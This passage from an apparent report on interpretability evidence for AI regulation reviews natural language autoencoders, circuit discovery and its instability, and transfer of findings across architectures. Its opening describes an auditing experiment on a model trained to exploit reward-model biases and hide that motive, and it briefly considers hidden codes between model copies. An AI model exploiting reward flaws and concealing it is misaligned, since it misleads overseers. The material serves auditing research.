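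Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test on a model with a planted motive. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to find the common motive behind these behaviours. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Sparse autoencoders did not help. They produced features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive.

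The difference is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs, and three features of the design limit what the result shows about an unfamiliar model. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the texts named particular biases but not the motive. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule that gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Most importantly, the verbaliser began as a copy of the target model and so had learned from the same invented documents. Its mentions of reward-model bias may have come partly from that training rather than from the activation. This does not matter if an auditor only wants a lead, but it makes the mentions weaker evidence of what the model represented at that moment.

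### Whether good reconstruction makes the words true

The training objective rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

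The verbaliser's words can carry their ordinary meaning and still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such an error may do little harm to reconstruction, because the chronicle's name points the reconstructor towards Korean history as well as a correct phrase would. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims. Reconstruction improved throughout training while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, which suggests that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee true explanations.

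Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. But the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. Claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test cannot be checked this way.

Editing the text and observing the model gives stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that it would end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed the other rhyme words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though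 the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The experiment supports the claim that the model planned the rhyme, but each further claim about a model's reasoning would need its own test.

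## Circuit analysis as evidence in a technical file

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. Circuit analysis tries to trace a behaviour through the model from prompt to answer and identify the parts responsible. The result resembles the account of a system's logic that the EU AI Act requires in the technical file for a high-risk system (the category with the Act's strictest product duties). A regulator can rely on that account only if a second competent analyst would reach much the same one.

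### How analysts find a circuit

Analysts start by choosing a narrow behaviour that they can measure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early transformer, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. Its raw score, or logit, for the right name averages 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and the researchers use this logit difference to measure the behaviour.

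The analyst then corrupts the prompt, removing the information the task depends on but keeping the grammar. Wang and colleagues did this with three unrelated names. For example, Gary and Nora go to the store, and Naomi gives the drink. No name appears twice, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer.

Next, the analyst runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The analyst then runs the original prompt again, but replaces the activation on one connection with its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, that connection has an effect of 1.5. If it barely changes, the connection matters little for this behaviour.

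GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level of detail that most of these studies use, so testing them one by one is slow. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a shortcut that estimates every connection's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient. If an activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated drop in the logit difference is 1.0. The connections whose scores exceed a threshold form the circuit. To check the circuit, the analyst replaces everything outside it and divides the remaining logit difference by the full model's. This ratio is the circuit's faithfulness.

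Wang and colleagues traced effects back from the output, largely by hand. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. (Each layer has 12 heads, which carry out separate attention calculations in parallel.) Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. The circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

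The circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model rules out repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding one raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, whereas an extra mention of John did not raise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

Their other tests exposed gaps. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, so a circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour can still omit much of what the model uses to produce it.

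### Attribution graphs for larger models

An attention head or a feed-forward layer can serve many unrelated functions, so a circuit made of such parts is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built circuits from sparse features instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers rather than its own input. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that excluded tokens the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

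To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as unexplained nodes and hold the attention weights at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The corrections also make the interactions between features linear. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the input of the next feature. These contributions are the arrows of an attribution graph. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping about a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

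*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They treat every graph as a hypothesis that needs this kind of test.

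The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers can work with that rate because they can choose their prompts, but a company that has to account for a particular decision cannot. The graphs also show what information moved from one word to another but not why the attention layers moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns.

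### How the test changes the score

The figure of 87 per cent for the GPT-2 circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score rose substantially when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they took replacement values from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent. Others gave scores below zero, which would mean that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

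Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent.

Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that such extremes are mostly harmless, because calculating the score involves dividing by the size of the model's own effect, which makes the score enormous when that effect is small. This explains the outliers but not why average scores change with the replacement method.

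A more recent paper, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), compared tests at two levels of detail. The stricter test keeps only the selected connections, while the looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Some choices of test also change what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero deletes even the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the parts of the model that work this out. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define the best circuit. A technical file that reports a circuit without the replacement method therefore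 makes an incomplete claim.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* measures how much such choices change what a company would write in its file. The study varies seven choices in the analysis of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
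|---|---|
| Method of scoring connections | 7, of which 6 ran |
| Values that replace removed activations | 7 |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for keeping connections | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the replacement methods do not use a corrupted prompt, so replacement and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The plan contained 18,480 specifications, or complete sets of choices. One scoring method crashed on every attempt because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. The threshold rule returned no circuit for 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a claim.

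Fixed code turned each circuit into a statement for the technical file. The main version specifies whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its wording could have varied from run to run.

The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements:

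F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of specifications and n is the number that lead to a given statement. Suppose ten analysts study the same model.

| Statement | Analysts | Agreeing pairs, in either order |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Late layers, sparse | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | 10 | 28 out of 10 × 9 = 90 |

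The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 69 per cent. The modal share, the share of analysts who reached the most common statement, is 50 per cent.

Mahale's 7,561 specifications gave these counts:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

The flip rate is 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, with a modal share of 41.1 per cent, attributes the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Someone who read two technical files, one with each statement, would get contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

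Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. A claim is "filable" at tolerance α if its modal share, the proportion of defensible specifications that lead to the most common statement, is at least 1 − α. At the loosest tolerance in the plan, 20 per cent, the modal share must be at least 80 per cent. None of the six versions of the statement passed. The simplest, written for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible forms, but its modal share was 72.9 per cent, and 39.5 per cent of pairs of specifications led to different forms.

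### Circuit size and the flip rate

For each of the seven choices, Mahale calculated the flip rate that would remain if a standards body prescribed that choice. Mahale also calculated the flip rate among circuits of equal size.

| What all analysts hold fixed | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2 |
| Random seed | 73.1 |
| Prompt wording | 72.3 |
| Corruption | 70.9 |
| Threshold | 70.7 |
| Scoring method | 70.2 |
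| Replacement values | 70.1 |
| Metric | 59.4 |
| Circuit size | 27.5 |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1 |

Prescribing the metric helps more than prescribing any other choice analysts make directly, but it still leaves a flip rate of 59.4 per cent. Circuit size matters far more. It is set indirectly, by the threshold rule, and ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, two analysts would still disagree in 27.1 per cent of cases about which layers were responsible.

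Differences in size also account for some of the low overlap between circuits. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of the connections found in either circuit. But a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Mahale's counts imply that about 18 per cent of all pairs combine these two sizes.

The smallest and largest circuits would both make poor evidence. About a third of the claims came from circuits with 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time, so an auditor would have good reason to reject them before comparing any statements. A circuit of 10,000 connections keeps almost a third of the model and so narrows down the explanation very little. But the disagreement also appears at sizes in between, with a flip rate of 51 per cent among circuits with 1,000 connections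 and 57 per cent among those with 2,000.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections. Statements from random circuits of the same size flipped 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for the discovered ones, so circuit discovery does find some structure in the model. The discovered circuits also overlapped by 14 per cent on average, about 45 times as much as two random circuits of 200 connections would.

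The same comparison shows a weakness in the filability rule. The discovered circuits with 5,000 connections all led to the same statement, as did those with 10,000. Random circuits of each size also always gave a single statement, because circuits this large touch every component in the model. A company could therefore pass the test by filing only very large circuits, even random ones. The rule measures only agreement, so a regulator would need separate evidence that the statement is faithful and specific. Mahale's protocol requires the company to list the defensible options and cite a source for each, but the company could also raise its modal share by listing too few, so someone else would have to check the list.

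### Whether different circuits do the same work

As with LIME and SHAP, two circuits can explain the same behaviour differently without either being wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, so the problem could be milder in models trained on more tasks.

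It persists in GPT-2, however. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits on the indirect object task, penalising connections already used in earlier circuits. The circuits in one pair had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Each circuit produced the right name on every prompt with the rest of the model set to zero. When the researchers instead removed one of the circuits, the rest of the model was right only about 46 per cent of the time. Both circuits therefore do well on the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, so those tests cannot show which one belongs in the file. Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose, so their result shows that such pairs can exist. Mahale's result indicates how often ordinary choices lead to different accounts.

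Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models on a copying task, using rare words in some runs and common words in others. The circuits looked specialised by word frequency, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that discovery algorithms pick from a set of interchangeable circuits.

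Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of prompts, compared with about 59.7 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit that performs little better than a coin toss will not agree with any other beyond chance, and many of these circuits had only 10 connections. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for circuits of every size, but the largest made few errors to compare. The result shows that the circuits in the pool are not all interchangeable, but it leaves open whether the good ones are.

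Even if they do, the file still has a problem, because Mahale's statements are about where in the model a behaviour arises. If many circuits in different places account for the behaviour equally well, that location depends on the analyst. Méloux and colleagues suggest a more pragmatic standard, under which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. The finding that a second mention of Mary raises the error rate to 23 per cent meets that standard, and any auditor can check it by running the model, whichever circuit led to it.

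Some of the variation reflects the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. An analyst who averages over templates may describe a circuit that the model uses for none of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only two prompt wordings, so the small effect of wording in its results may not hold for a wider range of wordings.

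Mahale's study covers one small model, one grammatical task and one software library, whereas a company would file evidence about something like a credit or hiring system. One person designed the code that turns circuits into statements. Other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave flip rates of 70 to 77 per cent, and leaving size out gave 57 per cent, but code based on what the components do instead of where they are might give a different result. Larger models have more layers and components over which analysts could disagree, though Mahale does not predict the direction of the effect. A smaller replication on another transformer, Pythia-160M, had a registered plan but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

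Researchers can make circuits much more stable by fixing the whole procedure. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97 per cent between runs with different seeds on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 80 to 100 per cent across three seeds in circuits for telling whether a noun refers to something alive. Both results are consistent with Mahale's, in which the seed made almost no difference. Barez and colleagues recommend testing circuits across seeds, settings and paraphrases, and comparing them with random component sets of the same size. If a regulator prescribed every setting, the files would match, but Chen and colleagues' two circuits suggest that different settings could produce equally consistent files listing almost entirely different connections.

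## Whether findings carry over to other architectures

When a developer replaces a model, an explanation of the old model stays useful only if it also holds for the new one. Studies use "transfer" for three different results. Suppose researchers find a direction in a transformer's activations that makes it refuse requests. Transfer could mean that the same code runs on Mamba and returns a direction, that this direction responds to the same prompts as the original, or that adding it to Mamba's activations makes Mamba refuse too. A tool can run on a new architecture without finding similar features, and similar features can play different causal roles.

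### Early tests on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three techniques developed for transformers on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they averaged a model's activations over answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that did not, and added the difference to the activations while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.20 in a transformer of similar size and training data, and it barely changed sycophancy in either.

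The tuned lens and probes for hidden knowledge both worked much as they do in transformers. The tuned lens uses a small trained translator for each layer to turn activations into a guess at the next word. To test the probes, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes fitted only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly, still recovered the right answers on prompts with "Bob".

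The tools therefore ran and often had an effect. But the researchers built the directions and probes from scratch for each model, so the results don't show whether Mamba and the transformers had learned the same features.

### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) directly compared features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a 130-million-parameter Mamba with the same tokeniser and training data. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer on both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations had the highest correlation with its own over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74.

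Two controls provide baselines for this figure. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, while more complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8.

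A comparison from September 2026 reports a more striking result, but on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98 per cent of features in Mamba-130m align strongly with one in Pythia-70m. They measured alignment with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, after finding that the best matches scored only 0.234 to 0.411. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens and share 52 of them score 52/148, just above 0.35, so a pair can count as aligned when nearly half of each feature's active tokens are not shared.

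The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Each Mamba feature had many candidate partners, which raises its best score by chance, and the study has no chance baseline to correct for this. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 on average, though autoencoder features are usually active much less often.

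The smaller dictionary may also explain the study's main example of a difference. One Mamba feature responded to hyphens, foreign capitals and slashes in web addresses, while the matching Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to mix patterns in one feature, but acknowledge that a small dictionary could also cause this.

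They also infer that circuit analysis and steering probably transfer well to state-space models, but their data do not test this. Two features can be active on the same tokens and affect the output differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits, but a functional similarity of 0.23. By its measure, only 5 per cent of features were transferable.

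### The same task by a different route

Showing that part of a model plays a causal role requires an intervention. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several architectures to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should continue with 3, which followed C earlier. The researchers corrupted the earlier C, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original activation at one position after the first layer. If restoring it at the 3 repairs the answer, the model has already associated C with 3 at that position. If the answer is repaired only by restoring the activation at the final C, the first layer has retrieved the answer directly.

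The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest models. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

| Architecture | Intact | Corrupted | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

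An auditor who looked in Mamba at the position that matters in the transformer would find almost nothing, but the two architectures work in partly similar ways. Arora and colleagues found that, within Mamba's layer, a short convolution forms the association by mixing each token with the few before it, and the state-space part then retrieves it. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that their pretrained Mamba's circuit for continuing repeated text also resembled a transformer's, except that the local convolution wrote a token's information into the state one position late.

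Whether the mechanism transfers thus depends on the level of description and on the training task. Both architectures associate and then retrieve, but they use different parts at different positions. Without short convolutions, Mamba could not learn the simple recall task at all, but it learned a two-layer solution like the transformer's when trained on a version with nested, sentence-like data.

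### Several causal locations in Mamba-2

A method that works on Mamba-1 can fail even on its successor, Mamba-2. Both versions have a gate that sets how strongly each token writes into the state, and it opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, call this the state sink. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own gate, and the channels that a simple probe picked out carried the effect. In Mamba-2, the channels in each head share a gate, and the location of the effect became ambiguous.

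In June 2026 they reported two ways of choosing the responsible heads. Set A contains heads whose gates respond to the start of a text but to no other kind of boundary, and set B contains those with the highest activation. In the larger model, each set had 254 heads and they shared only 13. Jiang and Zhang silenced each set, then only the heads that belonged to one set and not the other. The table shows how much more this raised the model's prediction loss than silencing equally many random heads. (A rise of 1 means the probability of the right token falls to about 37 per cent of its former value.)

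| Model and tokens predicted | All of A | All of B | Only in A | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B did at least as much damage as set A in every row, so the first probe had not found the only location. The evidence for several equally good circuits is weaker, because both sets still mattered without their shared heads only in the bottom row. In the row above, the heads found only in B did no more damage than random heads, so B's effect there depended on the 13 shared heads.

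The gate signal used to identify the heads also did not account for their effect. Altering the input-dependent part of the gate changed the loss by at most 0.16, whereas silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. Jiang and Zhang suspect the shared gate is responsible, though the two Mamba versions differ in other ways. They propose a check for any such finding that takes little compute, which is to choose the heads again with a different probe and then silence the heads on which the two probes disagree.

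### Representations before and after the decision

Results also differ among transformers. In May 2026, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables of two models' activations, with one row per prompt and each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

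where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, give each model a single activation and three prompts. If one model's values are −1, 0, 1 and the other's are −2, 0, 2, CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. If the second model's values are 1, −2, 1, the numerator is 0 and so is CKA. The measure ignores scale and rotation, so it can compare models of different widths.

Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not.

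However, neither number measures transfer. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, so a high value can come from the shared transformer design rather than from anything the models learned. A single direction can also transfer even when the value is low, because CKA summarises all the activations at once.

Usama and Chang's causal tests are more informative. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66 per cent of the time on another model, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang deleted the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers changed. The models share some information about correctness but seem to make little use of it.

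They also switched off attention heads one at a time in six models, testing each model on 30 problems it had answered correctly. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share them to save memory. Switching off the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of answers in four models labelled multi-head and 20 per cent in two labelled grouped-query. Usama and Chang infer that findings from multi-head attention, the older design, may not hold for grouped-query attention.

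This is weak support for the inference. The test used 30 problems, so 20 per cent is six answers. Removing one of 8 heads also takes away a larger share of a layer than removing one of 32. The labels look doubtful too, because the two Qwen2.5 models and the first-generation Gemma appear to share keys and values between heads. That would leave only one true multi-head model in the test.

### Directions carried across 110 pairs of models

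The November 2026 study *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It covers all 110 ordered pairs of 11 transformers with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, the researchers ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then carried over three tools: a direction that causes refusal, a direction that ranks candidate answers by correctness, and a probe for sentiment.

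They measured recovery, the carried tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own tool. If a model normally refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests, but refuses 92 per cent with its own refusal direction and 47 per cent with a carried one, recovery is (47 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 50 per cent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal (%) | Correctness, science questions (%) | Correctness, common misconceptions (%) |
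|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 |
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102 | 88 | 98 |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102 per cent. Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by coverage. Their method shrinks the map along any direction in which the fitting prompts vary little. In a simple case with independent directions, it multiplies each part of the tool by v / (v + λ), where v is the prompts' variation in that direction and λ is a penalty. The coverage score c is the tool's length after shrinking divided by its original length. For example, if a tool has parts 0.6 and 0.8, λ is 1, and v is 99 in the first direction and 0 in the second, the parts become 0.594 and 0. The score c is then 0.59, and the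 carried tool points 53 degrees away from the correct direction. Adding prompts so that v is also 99 in the second direction raises c to 0.99 and removes the error in direction.

They prove that, when two models correspond linearly on the prompts in question, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own obeys

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair. In the experiments, refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

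Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 102 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. When the fitting data include harmful and harmless prompts, the map can learn where each group lies in the target. The carried direction then approximates the target's own difference between the groups, which could happen even if the models represented refusal in unrelated ways. Indeed, a direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97 per cent. The 54 per cent from ordinary questions is stronger evidence, because those prompts did not supply the contrast between harmful and harmless.

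Other researchers have transferred whole dictionaries of features between models. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped labelled autoencoder features from Gemma 2 onto GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. Without training a new autoencoder for Llama, they used a chess feature to find units in Llama that respond to chess commentary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains one dictionary on two models at once and uses it to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, with similar effects on both. The models in both studies are also all transformers, despite the second paper's title.

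### Mixture-of-experts models and the search for circuits

In an ordinary transformer, an analyst can test one fixed list of connections. A mixture-of-experts model selects some of its components separately for each token. Qwen3.6 selects 8 of 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, which allows about 410 trillion sets per layer. Gemma 4 selects 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore rely on experts that the model does not select on another.

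Experts in a mixture-of-experts model do not seem to specialise in one subject each. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features. Explanations built on this idea predicted routing in the open model gpt-oss-20b about 65 per cent more accurately than earlier explanations based on token statistics.

Interventions are also harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, replacing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect combines the activation's own contribution with the effects of new routing. Suppose a layer uses only its top expert. Expert A has a router score of 2.0 and adds 1.0 to the answer's score, while expert B has a router score of 1.9 and would subtract 0.5. An edit that lowers A's router score by 0.2 makes the layer select B instead, and the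 answer's score falls by 1.5. A gradient doesn't capture this drop because it measures the effect of a very small change, under which the layer would still select A.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested gradient-based predictions by replacing experts in up to three layers. On Qwen3.6, the average error was 0.0553. It fell to 0.0002 when they stopped later layers from switching experts, even though the interventions kept 91 per cent of their average effect. Using 20 gradient samples instead of 5 barely reduced the error.

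Their own method estimates the switches from the recorded outputs of experts that the model did not select. On Qwen3.6 it found 79 per cent of the five most influential combinations, compared with 63 per cent for the gradient baseline. It takes more computation than running the edited model, so it doesn't yet make the search more efficient. Holding the selected experts fixed makes the gradient shortcut accurate, but then the analyst learns what the edit would do in a model whose routing cannot change.

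### Where the results conflict

The studies seem to conflict partly because they tested different things. Usama and Chang found that models make little use of shared information about correctness. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness direction only to rank answers, never to steer, so both results can be true. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise finds that the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for steering a model. The first two studies also roughly agree about the middle layers, where Armstrong and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.84.

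Studies conflict on how well steering transfers between model families. Armstrong and colleagues found that refusal transferred as well between families as within them. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports strong transfer between Llama models but much weaker transfer from Llama to Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues also cite work by Syed in which directions mapped across families changed behaviour about as much as random ones. In a study by Agarwal, summarised in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred directions succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time and a model's own directions 68.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was 65.7 per cent. Poor coverage could explain some of these failures, but the studies also differ in their tools, maps and measures of success.

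None of the cross-family steering studies settles whether a causal finding in a transformer also holds in Mamba or a mixture of experts. To test this, researchers could train all three architectures on the same data, with several seeds each, and use a recall task with thousands of possible answers, like that of Arora and colleagues. They would fit a map from one model's activations to another's on some answers and test it on others, so that it could not succeed just by learning the difference between two groups of prompts. They would then copy a mapped activation into the second model and check whether its output changed to the answer that the activation encoded. They would do this in early and late layers, and with expert choices both free and fixed.

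Transfer between seeds of one architecture would be the baseline. If the optimistic account is right, transfer between architectures should come close to that baseline at every depth. If Usama and Chang are right, it should come close in the early layers but fall well short after the decision, even where the features still match.

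## Written reasoning as an explanation

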